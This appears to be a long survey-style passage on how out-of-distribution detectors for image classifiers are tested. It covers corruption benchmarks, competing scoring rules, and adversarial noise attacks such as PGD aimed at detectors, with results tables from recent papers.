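The CIFAR severities have the same numbers as those in ImageNet-C but different strengths, so severity 5 in a CIFAR experiment is not the same test as severity 5 in an ImageNet experiment. In YAMLE's code, σ for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-sized images runs from 0.04 to 0.10, so the strongest CIFAR setting falls between severities 1 and 2 for ImageNet. Using weaker noise makes some sense because a 32-by-32-pixel image has little detail to lose.

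### Three ways to turn it into a test for detectors

The mCE counts wrong labels, so it can't score a detector, which doesn't give labels. Some detector papers use these benchmarks only to check the classifier. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, uses CIFAR-10-C to confirm that its adjustments to the network leave average accuracy unchanged. To test the detector itself, a researcher has to decide which images to corrupt and what the detector should do with them.

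Some benchmarks corrupt only the familiar images. BROAD does this, as do Karmacharya and colleagues, who count ImageNet-C as a shift that the detector should flag. Clean ImageNet pictures are then the familiar set and their corrupted versions are the unfamiliar set, so the score measures whether the detector can detect degradation. In a full-spectrum test, the detector should instead accept a snowy picture of a known class and reject only new classes, so the score measures whether it can ignore a change in appearance. A detector that is very sensitive to snow will do well on the first test and badly on the second.

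The full-spectrum demand is hard to meet. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a version in which all the familiar images have changed in appearance, while the unfamiliar ones differ only in class. It uses collections such as sketches and artistic renditions instead of program-made corruptions. Energy had an AUROC of 59.4% and ViM 64.7%. The paper's own method, which checks whether the parts of an object fit together, reached 79.6% but processes only about one image a second. Its fast version reached 68.3%.

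Corrupting only the unfamiliar images tests whether poor image quality can hide a new object. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) tested this with 22 corruptions and two detectors, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance. For Mahalanobis distance, blur and geometric changes multiplied the miss rate by about five on two of the unfamiliar datasets and lowered it modestly on two others. The increases are unexpected, since a blurred mailbox differs from the clean training images in both content and quality and should be easier to detect. A corruption may therefore expose a new object or disguise it, depending on the detector and the object. The worst-of-75 corruption test is a strict version of corrupting only the unfamiliar images.

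The third option is to corrupt both sets. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, argue that this is closest to what a camera encounters. Snow, for example, falls on known and unknown vehicles alike. In their main tests, they apply each of the 15 corruptions at severity 5 to the familiar pictures and to five unfamiliar datasets, and feed the detector batches of 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images. The AUROC and miss rate are averages over 100 such batches. Because both sets are equally degraded, detecting the corruption doesn't improve the score, which measures whether the detector can still tell new classes from known ones.

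The table gives some of their results for ImageNet, as average AUROC in percent over the five unfamiliar datasets.

| Detector | Uses stored training statistics | Both sets clean | Both sets corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| Energy | No | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| ODIN | No | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | Yes | 80.6 | 26.3 |
| ViM | Yes | 87.6 | 30.3 |
| DART (their own) | No | 96.1 | 89.1 |

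ViM goes from the best of the five older methods here to far worse than guessing. Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest that detectors like ViM and Mahalanobis distance compare every image with statistics from clean training data, and that heavy corruption shifts the features so far that these statistics no longer apply. Instead of stored statistics, DART uses two running averages, one of the features of images that seem familiar and one of the features of images that seem unfamiliar. It updates both with each batch and scores an image by which average it is closer to.

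The collapse did not recur in the CIFAR-100 experiment, where ViM fell only from 75.6% to 62.9%. The noise is much milder at that image size, and the CIFAR-100 network was trained with AugMix, a method meant to make networks more robust. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered, or whether something else about the two networks did.

Corrupting both sets also hides one kind of failure. A deployed detector usually has a threshold chosen on clean images, and in heavy snow it might reject nearly everything, including known objects. The AUROC wouldn't reveal this, and neither would the miss rate, which uses a threshold in each batch that 95% of the *corrupted* familiar images pass.

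Corrupting both sets at the same severity also matters. When Lee, Yang and colleagues corrupted the familiar images at severity 5 and the unfamiliar plant images from iNaturalist at severity 1, DART's AUROC dropped from 90.37% to 0.29%. DART still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it scored the familiar images as the more unfamiliar ones. The researchers consider such a mismatch unlikely when all the images come from one place at one time. That seems fair for fog, but a dirty windscreen or a single fast-moving object may degrade only part of a scene.

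### Severity, averages and worst cases

Every test of this kind requires a severity level, and the choice can determine the result. BROAD uses only severity 5, as do Lee, Yang and colleagues in their main tests. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for adjusting the internal representations of vision models, omits severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object completely. Kozyra and Reinert use all five severities and 19 corruption types.

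Stronger noise makes corruption easier to detect, which helps a detector that has to flag corrupted images but makes the task harder for one that has to accept them. If the noise is so strong that nobody can see the dog in a picture, it is no longer reasonable to expect a detector to accept the picture as familiar.

Nor does performance always change steadily with severity. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for testing detectors, added Gaussian noise at five levels. Detection generally got worse as the noise increased. But for KNN, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images, it improved at levels four and five on the more distant kinds of unfamiliar image. The paper suggests that noise may add cues that help this detector. (The strongest noise there had a σ of 0.1, which in ImageNet-C would be between severities 1 and 2.)

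After testing each corruption, researchers have to combine the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich average them, which suits their purpose because they study corruptions that no attacker chooses, such as bad weather. But a detector's performance under one corruption, such as fog, can differ greatly from its average. When Lee, Yang and colleagues tested DART with CIFAR-100 against images of textures, its average AUROC was about 81%, with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points across the 15 corruption types.

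The alternative is to keep the worst result for each image. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of unfamiliar images under each of the 75 corruptions, so they have the same average. If the first detector always misses the same images, its worst-case miss rate is also 5%. If the second detector's misses are independent of each other, the chance that it misses an image in at least one version is 1 − 0.95<sup>75</sup>, or about 98%. The worst case is the right number if someone can choose the corruption, or if one miss in a long drive is enough to cause an accident, but it is a poor measure of how often misses happen.

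### When the training data already contains the corruption

A corruption test is meant to show a model something new, so it fails if the model has trained on the same distortion. One remedy is to hold some corruptions out of training. *BIRD* (2025), a method for transferring robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the main ImageNet-C corruptions and tests the second on the four extra ones. This works when researchers control the training data, but not for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images that nobody has catalogued.

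Li and colleagues searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures for all four groups. They also compared the datasets using FID, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C. Their remaining evidence is that models trained on web images perform much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. This is weaker evidence that the LAION-C distortions are new, because a distortion can also be hard because it hides the object, and the strongest version of their "stickers" distortion covers more than 90% of it.

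LAION-C has six distortions at five levels each. Li and colleagues applied them to ImageNet validation images sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave more than 130,000 distorted images. To measure how well people recognize such images, they had 19 students label a total of 11,400 in a darkened booth. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for accurate blocks of trials.

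The table compares the best person on each distortion with the best of the 18 models whose results Li and colleagues list in full. The last column shows results for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. All figures are percent accuracy, averaged over the five levels. Guessing would give about 6%.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
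| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 78.2 | 78.7 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2 | 55.3 | 18.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6 | 63.4 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 21.2 |
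| Stickers | Pastes in 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 7.0 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and beat them by a wide margin on the others. Each student worked on only two of the six distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six. Only a few years earlier, people did far better than models in such experiments. Li and colleagues add that the models seem to work differently from people. People and models tend to fail on different pictures, and when stickers cover much of a picture, a model may be recognising the background that shows between them.

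They also checked whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information for a model to solve them. After training on the distortions, one large model improved from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. That training means the model can no longer be tested fairly on them, but its improvement shows that the difficulty isn't just missing information.

Li and colleagues tested classifiers, not detectors, but their argument also matters for any detector built on a web-trained model. Such a detector may be right to accept a blurred photo of a dog, yet a benchmark that treats ImageNet-C images as out-of-distribution will count this as a miss. A low score could therefore mean either that the detector is weak or that the model's training data included similar images.

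Tests that corrupt both sets avoid this problem, because the right answer depends only on the class. A web-trained model has probably seen even the "new" classes in training, so in practice "new" means "not on the list of labels". Lee, Yang and colleagues ran their test on CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions. The three best existing detectors for such models had AUROCs between 93.8% and 97.1% on clean images. With both sets at severity 5, they scored between 81.4% and 84.2%, a loss of 11 to 15 points. Softmax confidence lost about as much on the ImageNet-trained network. The comparison is rough because the detectors and networks differ, but CLIP's detectors still did worse on corrupted images even though CLIP had probably seen such corruptions in training.

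## Should a detector reject a degraded picture of a familiar object?

When a detector rejects a picture of a dog obscured by snow, a tester can count that as a success or a false alarm. The picture alone doesn't determine which it should be, and researchers have adopted three different rules for deciding.

In full-spectrum testing, the detector should accept the snowy dog, because the classifier has a correct label for it. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the aim as classifying every familiar image correctly, clean or shifted, while still rejecting new classes. This rule suits a system that collects rejected images to learn new classes from them, a use that *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) mentions. Someone has to sort the collected images, and degraded pictures of familiar classes waste that person's time.

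In broad detection, the detector should reject the degraded picture of the dog. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that any kind of shift can affect a system's accuracy and safety. They also consider some warnings useful when the classifier is still correct, such as a warning about an attack that failed to change the label.

In failure detection, the right decision depends on the classifier. If it labels the picture "dog", the detector should accept, and if it says "wolf", the detector should reject. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a classifier *f* as the set of images that it gets right:

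$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here Ω(*x*) is the true label. An image outside this set is "out of model scope", and a perfect detector would reject exactly those images.

Their main argument is that nobody can say where familiar images end. They show CIFAR-10 pictures at increasing brightness. The classifier is right on 93.7% of the originals, and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Any cut-off between "familiar" and "unfamiliar" along this scale is subjective, but a tester can check whether the classifier gave the right label. A tester could instead call a whole set of images unfamiliar once accuracy on it drops below some level. That rule is clear, but it doesn't determine whether a detector should reject a single image.

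Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, add that in most work on out-of-distribution detection, researchers say their main purpose is to detect classifier errors, but then test whether the detector identifies a shift in the data instead.

Failure detection has problems too. At the highest brightness, some pictures are so washed out that Guérin and colleagues wonder whether one of them still shows a dog. If nobody can tell, the true label is as unclear as the boundary was. Which images the detector should reject also changes whenever the classifier does. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that makes the classifier worse by retraining it may get a better detection score, because the added errors may be easy to detect.

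### One detector, three scores

Suppose a tester blurs 1,000 familiar images, and the classifier gets 700 of them right. The detector does this:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 300 images with a wrong label | 250 | 50 |
| 700 images with a correct label | 350 | 350 |

The detector rejected 600 of the 1,000 shifted images. In a full-spectrum test, these are all false alarms, and a 60% false alarm rate is terrible. In broad detection, they are all correct, but catching 60% of the shifted images is mediocre. In failure detection, the detector caught 250 of the 300 errors (83%), but its other 350 rejections were not errors, so its precision is 42%.

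The detector cut the number of accepted wrong labels from 300 to 50, but it also rejected 350 correct ones. Accuracy on the accepted images rose from 70% to 87.5%. Guérin and colleagues call the two sides of this trade-off safety and availability, where availability means that the system is ready to give a correct answer when someone needs one.

The right score depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejection prompts a technician to clean the lens, the score to use is the 60% detection rate, whether or not the classifier labeled a particular blurred picture correctly. If a rejection only cancels the label, the detector should be judged on whether it rejects the images the classifier gets wrong. If rejected images go to people who define new classes, all 600 rejections should count against the detector.

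### Sketches look stranger than new objects

The full-spectrum rule assumes that a detector can tell a new object from a known one that looks odd. To test this, Yang and colleagues needed new classes whose pictures otherwise resemble ImageNet's. They started from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, so that known and new classes had been collected in the same way.

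Then they removed anything that might be a known class under another name. "Frozen dessert" overlaps with "ice cream", violas look like violins, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. They also dropped all living things, because the label hierarchy is unreliable for them. After about 26 hours of checking by hand, they had ImageNet-OOD, which contains 31,807 images from 637 classes.

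The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, for four of the nine detectors tested on 13 convolutional networks. ImageNet-OOD is always the unfamiliar set, and only the familiar images change.

| Detector | Clean ImageNet | Corrupted ImageNet | Art and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
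| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |

All nine detectors scored below 50% on the renditions and the sketches. ViM rated a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a clean photograph of a new one about two times out of three. This test is harsher than the usual full-spectrum test because the last three columns contain no clean familiar images.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the renditions are further from ImageNet than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD are. They used a network trained on a different photo collection to measure each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet picture, then sorted each dataset into 100 groups by distance. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (which clips large feature values) detected the renditions better than the new classes. So these detectors respond more strongly to a change of style than to a new object, at least by this measure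 of distance.

Zooming in on a familiar object can make a detector rate it as much less familiar. Every detector tested on one photograph of an ostrich rated it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. The classifier still recognised the ostrich in a zoomed-in version with 98% confidence, which is higher than its confidence on 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, but ViM rated that version as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images.

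The clean column is also unfavorable to newer detectors. A detector called ASH-B beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from another source, but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beat softmax by even one point. This is consistent with the suspicion of Rozumnyi and colleagues that detectors exploit differences between image sources. However, ImageNet-OOD contains no plants or animals, so it can't test detectors on new species.

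Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no image is familiar to them and the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored heavily blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the response to corruption therefore exists before training. Training can reverse its direction, since Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that the energy score on a trained ResNet-50 separated noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of 97.9%.

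### How large is the gap in 2026?

Newer detectors still perform much worse in full-spectrum tests. *Ranked Activation Shift* introduces RAS, a detector that sorts an image's feature values, replaces each with the average value at that rank in familiar images, and computes an energy score from the result. The paper compares RAS with many older detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50, first with only clean familiar images and then with clean and shifted ones together. The figures are average AUROC, in percent, over the same five unfamiliar datasets.

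| Detector | Ordinary test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.6 | 67.7 |
| Energy | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| ViM | 84.4 | 69.1 |
| RAS with energy | 86.6 | 70.3 |
| GradNorm (uses the size of a gradient) | 83.3 | 75.2 |
| ASH (removes small feature values, enlarges the rest) | 89.7 | 76.3 |

The losses range from 8 to 17 points. ASH, an older method, came first in the full-spectrum test. GradNorm scored below energy in the ordinary test but more than eight points above it in the full-spectrum test, so the ordinary ranking is a poor guide to which methods do well in the full-spectrum test.

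The averages combine datasets with very different drops. Adding shifted familiar images lowered ViM's score only from 98.0% to 93.1% on textures. On SSB-Hard, a set of new classes that resemble known ones, ViM fell from 65.5% to 45.9% and RAS from 71.0% to 51.5%, which leaves both detectors close to chance or below it.

Vision-language models might do better. CLIP, for example, classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, so a sketch of a dog may still match "dog". *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests many detectors of this kind, including its own, CoOD, which checks the parts of an object. MCM computes softmax confidence from the picture's similarities to the class names. CSP also compares the picture with words for things outside those classes. The table gives AUROC in percent for detectors using CLIP without further training.

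| Detector | ImageNet photographs as familiar | ObjectNet photographs as familiar | Shifted ImageNet variants as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 81.3 | 92.8 | 61.3 |
| MCM | 93.6 | 89.3 | 66.3 |
| CSP | 97.4 | 99.0 | 65.0 |
| CoOD | 97.3 | 93.6 | 79.6 |

The first two columns use the same 104 classes and the same unfamiliar images, which show scenes, plants and textures. ObjectNet shows known objects at odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds. As expected, MCM's miss rate at 5% false alarms rose from 23.8% to 40.0% when ObjectNet replaced ImageNet. But two detectors improved, including CSP, whose miss rate fell from 11.7% to 4.0%.

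The improvement from vision-language models vanishes in the last column, where the familiar images are sketches, renditions and other variants of 314 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar ones are ordinary ImageNet photographs of the other 686. CSP drops to 65.0%. All four detectors score 18 to 32 points lower than in the first column, but the classes and the unfamiliar images have changed too, so the shift in appearance doesn't explain the whole drop. CSP's 99.0% on ObjectNet is probably due in large part to unfamiliar images that are easy to recognise as scenes or textures.

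A low full-spectrum score isn't always a fault. The classifier gets many of the shifted images wrong, and rejecting those images prevents errors but lowers the detector's score.

### A perfect detector can miss ordinary errors

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector to see what would happen if someone built one. They could do this because the tester in a benchmark knows which images are unfamiliar. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with a covariate shift (brightness, blur or pixelation) and three with adversarial noise. They ran each of the resulting 27 test sets on two networks.

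The perfect detector was a poor error detector in many of these tests. Even with new classes, its median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of the 18 experiments it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. Recall was even lower for covariate shifts and adversarial noise. Precision was perfect for new classes, where every label the classifier assigns is wrong by definition, but considerably lower for the other two kinds of shift.

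Suppose the blur example also included 1,000 clean images, and the classifier labeled 950 of them correctly. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject all 1,000 blurred images and accept all the clean ones. It would catch 300 of the classifier's 350 errors (86%) and miss the 50 on clean images. But 700 of the 1,000 labels it discarded (70%) would have been correct.

The exact recall depends on the mix of images, and these tests contain many unfamiliar ones, which raises the detector's recall. When a system rarely receives images of new classes, most of its errors are on familiar ones. If only 10 images in 1,000 show a new class, and the classifier gets 5% of the rest wrong, there are about 60 errors, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 10 of them.

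Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors. Outside-the-box, which draws boxes around the training activations, caught the most errors but not the most unfamiliar images. The comparison isn't quite even, because Outside-the-box has a built-in boundary, while the other five used whichever threshold gave the best test result.

They also conclude that a detector meant to catch errors shouldn't learn what is normal from training images that the classifier gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but some of these were extreme outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving out such images raised the average recall of Outside-the-box from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

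### Softmax confidence is hard to beat at finding errors

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields that all try to catch a classifier's errors. For each threshold, they calculate the risk:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted images with a wrong label}}{\text{all accepted images}}$$

In the blur example, the risk is 30% if the detector accepts everything and 50/400 = 12.5% if it accepts 40% of the images. Coverage is the share of images accepted, and averaging the risk over all thresholds gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). A lower AURC is better, and a method can achieve it by ranking the errors better or by helping the classifier make fewer of them, so a method can't gain by making the classifier less accurate.

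This changed at least one published result. ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, ranked errors better than a softmax score averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the classifier switched off. But the training that allows such runs also made the classifier more accurate, and on clean CIFAR-100 images the averaged softmax let through 67.0 errors per 1,000 accepted images, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet.

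The study covers six familiar datasets, including wildlife photographs and medical images. Its shifts include new classes, unseen varieties of known classes (such as a new breed of ape), and the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities. The table shows some of the results for a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, given as errors per 1,000 accepted images, averaged over thresholds.

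| Score | Clean | Unseen varieties | Corruptions | New classes: CIFAR-10 | New classes: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 | 456 |
| Largest logit | 23.5 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 226 | 452 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 | 470 |

The two specialised detectors did slightly better on some new classes and worse everywhere else. Across the study, softmax confidence or its averaged version was best or close to best on clean images and on nearly all covariate shifts.

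Softmax may have been underrated before. With 32-bit numbers, a confident network produces many probabilities that round to exactly 1, so those images can't be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting misclassified images from 85.9% to 94.9%.

Jaeger and colleagues tested few out-of-distribution detectors and did not test energy or ViM. Yang and colleagues tested both, and softmax confidence still scored highest in all five of their failure-detection tests. On corrupted ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD combined, it scored 80.8%, compared with 76.9% for the largest logit, 75.5% for energy and 70.7% for ViM.

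They also found why the largest logit can beat softmax at detecting new classes but lose to it at detecting errors on the same images. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but the largest logit rated ImageNet pictures that the classifier got wrong as more familiar than softmax did. This improves its results on new-class detection, because those pictures show known classes, but makes errors harder to catch.

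### Why one benchmark found no conflict

Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that methods rank similarly on BROAD, their benchmark of five kinds of shift, whether the task is to detect shifted images or to detect the errors that the shift causes. They suggested, more optimistically, that it may be possible to pursue both aims without sacrificing either.

Much of this agreement comes from the design of the error test. It compares shifted images that the classifier gets wrong with *clean* images that it gets right, and leaves out shifted images with a correct label. In the blur example, that removes the bottom row of the table, including the 350 correct labels that the detector cancelled. The test then compares 300 blurred errors with sharp, correctly labelled pictures, so a detector that only measured blur would do very well.

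The severity of the corruption also matters. At the full strength that BROAD uses, the ResNet-50 classified only 5.7% of noisy images correctly, 15.0% of blurred ones and 15.6% of snowy ones. Brightness was the exception, with 55.6% correct. When nearly every noisy image is misclassified, rejecting the noisy images is almost the same as rejecting the misclassified ones. Jaeger and colleagues averaged over all five severities and kept the correctly classified images in, so their detectors had to find the errors among images that were all corrupted.

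The choice of dataset seems to matter less. Jaeger and colleagues used CIFAR for their corruptions and BROAD uses ImageNet, but softmax also did best on corrupted ImageNet when Yang and colleagues kept the correctly labelled pictures in. The metrics also differ, because AURC takes the classifier's accuracy into account and AUROC doesn't, but with one fixed classifier this difference can't change which score ranks its errors best.

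Even in BROAD's own results, the agreement is weaker for corruptions than the summary suggests. On the vision transformer, softmax confidence ranked 15th of 17 at detecting corrupted images and 4th at detecting errors on them. DICE ranked 2nd at the first task and 14th at the second. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For adversarial noise it is about 0.85, so the claim is better supported there. Some of the differences in rank mean little, because ten of the 17 error-detection scores lie between 94.0% and 96.4%.

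The clearest evidence comes from clean images, where a detector cannot find errors by detecting a shift. All-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best single detector of corruptions on the vision transformer, with an AUROC of 95.6%. But it scored 54.9%, close to guessing, at finding the classifier's errors on clean ImageNet pictures, while softmax confidence scored 89.2%.

Combining scores can produce a detector that does fairly well at both detecting corrupted images and finding errors on clean ones. The fast version of BROAD's ensemble, which includes softmax confidence and all-layer Mahalanobis distance, scored 91.6% on the first task and 85.8% on the second, a few points below the specialized detector for each.

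## How is adversarial noise aimed at a detector?

Adversarial noise is a change computed for a specific image and model, and it can be too faint for a person to notice. Image corruptions, by contrast, are applied the same way regardless of the model being tested. The attacks in BROAD all targeted classifiers. To test a detector directly, researchers compute noise that changes its unfamiliarity score.

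### The budget and the search

The tester first decides how large the noise may be. An L∞ budget of ε means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε:

$$\Omega_\varepsilon(x) = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } x+\delta \text{ is a valid image}\}$$

Here δ is the noise and *i* indexes the image's colour values. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these values. Papers usually write ε as a fraction of the brightness scale. With ε = 8/255, a mid-grey value of 128 may become anything from 120 to 136, and all 3,072 values may change at once.

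Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for harmful noise within the budget. To make an unfamiliar image look familiar, it works like this:

1. Add random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the unfamiliarity score, which gives the direction and rate at which the score changes as each colour value rises.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that lowers the score.
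4. Clip the result, so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the 0–255 scale.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x S(x + \delta_t)\big)$$

Suppose the random noise moves a value from 128 to 131, the budget is 8, and the step is 1. If raising this value always raises the score, PGD subtracts 1 at each step. The value reaches 120 after 11 steps, and clipping keeps it there. Chen and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of 1/255. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

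PGD finds effective noise, but not always the most effective, so a longer search can reveal more misses. When Chen and colleagues increased the search from 40 steps to 100 and restarted it from five random points, the miss rate of one CIFAR-100 detector rose from 76.27% to 87.13%.

### The worst-case miss rate

In the notation used so far, the quantity that PGD estimates is

$$\text{worst-case miss rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Omega_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{S(x+\delta) < \tau\}\Big]$$

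*Q* is the distribution of unfamiliar images. The term in curly brackets is 1 if the detector accepts the noisy image and 0 if it rejects it. The threshold τ stays at the value set on clean familiar images, for example the value at which the detector rejects 5% of them.

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may choose different noise for each image. Suppose there are four unfamiliar images and only two possible noise patterns. The detector accepts images 1 and 2 with pattern A, and image 3 with pattern B. The worst-case miss rate is 75%. If the maximum were outside the average, the attacker would have to use one pattern for all four images, and the rate would be 50%.

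### Misses and false alarms

If an attacker makes an unfamiliar image look familiar, the detector misses it and the system accepts a wrong label, such as a speed limit sign for a mailbox. Reversing the sign of the step makes a familiar image look unfamiliar instead. The detector then raises a false alarm, and the system discards a label that may have been correct. Repeated false alarms make a car's camera unusable.

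*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that noise can shift a detector's score in either direction. The tests used a large vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. Faint noise raised the Mahalanobis score of a familiar image, a crab, from about 1,000 to about 2,800, a typical score for unfamiliar images. It lowered the score of an unfamiliar image, an airplane, from about 2,800 to about 600.

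Fort then attacked 128 unfamiliar images, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale. The AUROC fell from 94.3% to 27.5% for softmax confidence, from 98.0% to 41.3% for Mahalanobis distance, and from 94.7% to below 10% for a detector based on CLIP. It fell least, from 97.1% to 71.8%, for Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to one bell-shaped distribution fitted to all the familiar images together. The attack was easier because Fort first enlarged the small CIFAR images to the 384 by 384 pixels that the transformer takes, which gave the attack 144 times as many pixels to alter.

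*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested the two directions separately, with 40 steps of PGD. The table shows some of the AUROCs in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. GEN scores images based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities. PRO changes each image slightly to lower the model's confidence, then scores the changed image.

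| Detector | False alarms, 2/255 | Misses, 2/255 | False alarms, 4/255 | Misses, 4/255 | False alarms, 8/255 | Misses, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 68.4 | 57.8 | 48.7 | 25.1 | 27.9 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 72.3 | 55.2 | 51.2 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| GEN | 72.0 | 56.9 | 52.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| PRO with GEN | 81.8 | 73.0 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 56.0 | 10.5 |

Noise that causes misses did more damage to all four detectors than noise that causes false alarms, at every budget. In these tests, PRO helped against both kinds of noise, and about equally at 4/255. At 8/255, it raised GEN's AUROC by 30 points against false alarms but by only 7 against misses. On CIFAR-100, PRO sometimes helped against only one kind of noise, so testing with that kind alone would overstate its benefit. At 4/255, adding PRO to the fDBD detector raised the AUROC from 32.9% to 38.8% when the noise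 caused false alarms, but lowered it from 30.4% to 28.4% when the noise caused misses.

Stoica and colleagues' own detector, ROSS, scores 25 randomly noisy copies of each image and uses the median and spread of the scores. With GEN as the underlying score, it reached 72.0% and 71.6% in the two directions at 4/255. However, the attack followed the gradient of GEN, not of ROSS as a whole. They also attacked ROSS itself, using five copies, which did slightly less damage. This is somewhat reassuring, but a better attack on the full method may exist.

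### Noise aimed at the classifier

Much of the published testing uses noise aimed at the classifier instead of the detector. The attacker raises the classifier's error on a familiar image until the label is wrong, and the unfamiliarity score changes only as a side effect. The detector must then reject the altered image. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) distinguishes "robust OOD detection", which means withstanding noise meant to deceive the detector, from "unified robustness", which means handling attacks and unfamiliar inputs with a single approach.

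In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) aimed noise at classifiers and measured whether 16 detectors, none of which needs retraining, could detect it. The noise budget was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows AUROC in percent for five of the detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and masked PGD changes a patch of 60 by 60 pixels with no limit on the size of the change.

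| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 10.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 4.1 | 70.5 | 60.8 | 22.2 |
| KNN (distance to nearest training images) | 55.7 | 68.4 | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 90.0 |

Energy's 0.1% is an extreme case of the reversal seen in BROAD, with nearly every attacked image rated as more familiar than nearly every clean one. Mahalanobis distance has the opposite pattern. It detects PGD almost perfectly but does about as well as chance on DeepFool, which makes a much subtler change. So an attack that is very good at fooling the classifier may be easy for a particular detector to catch.

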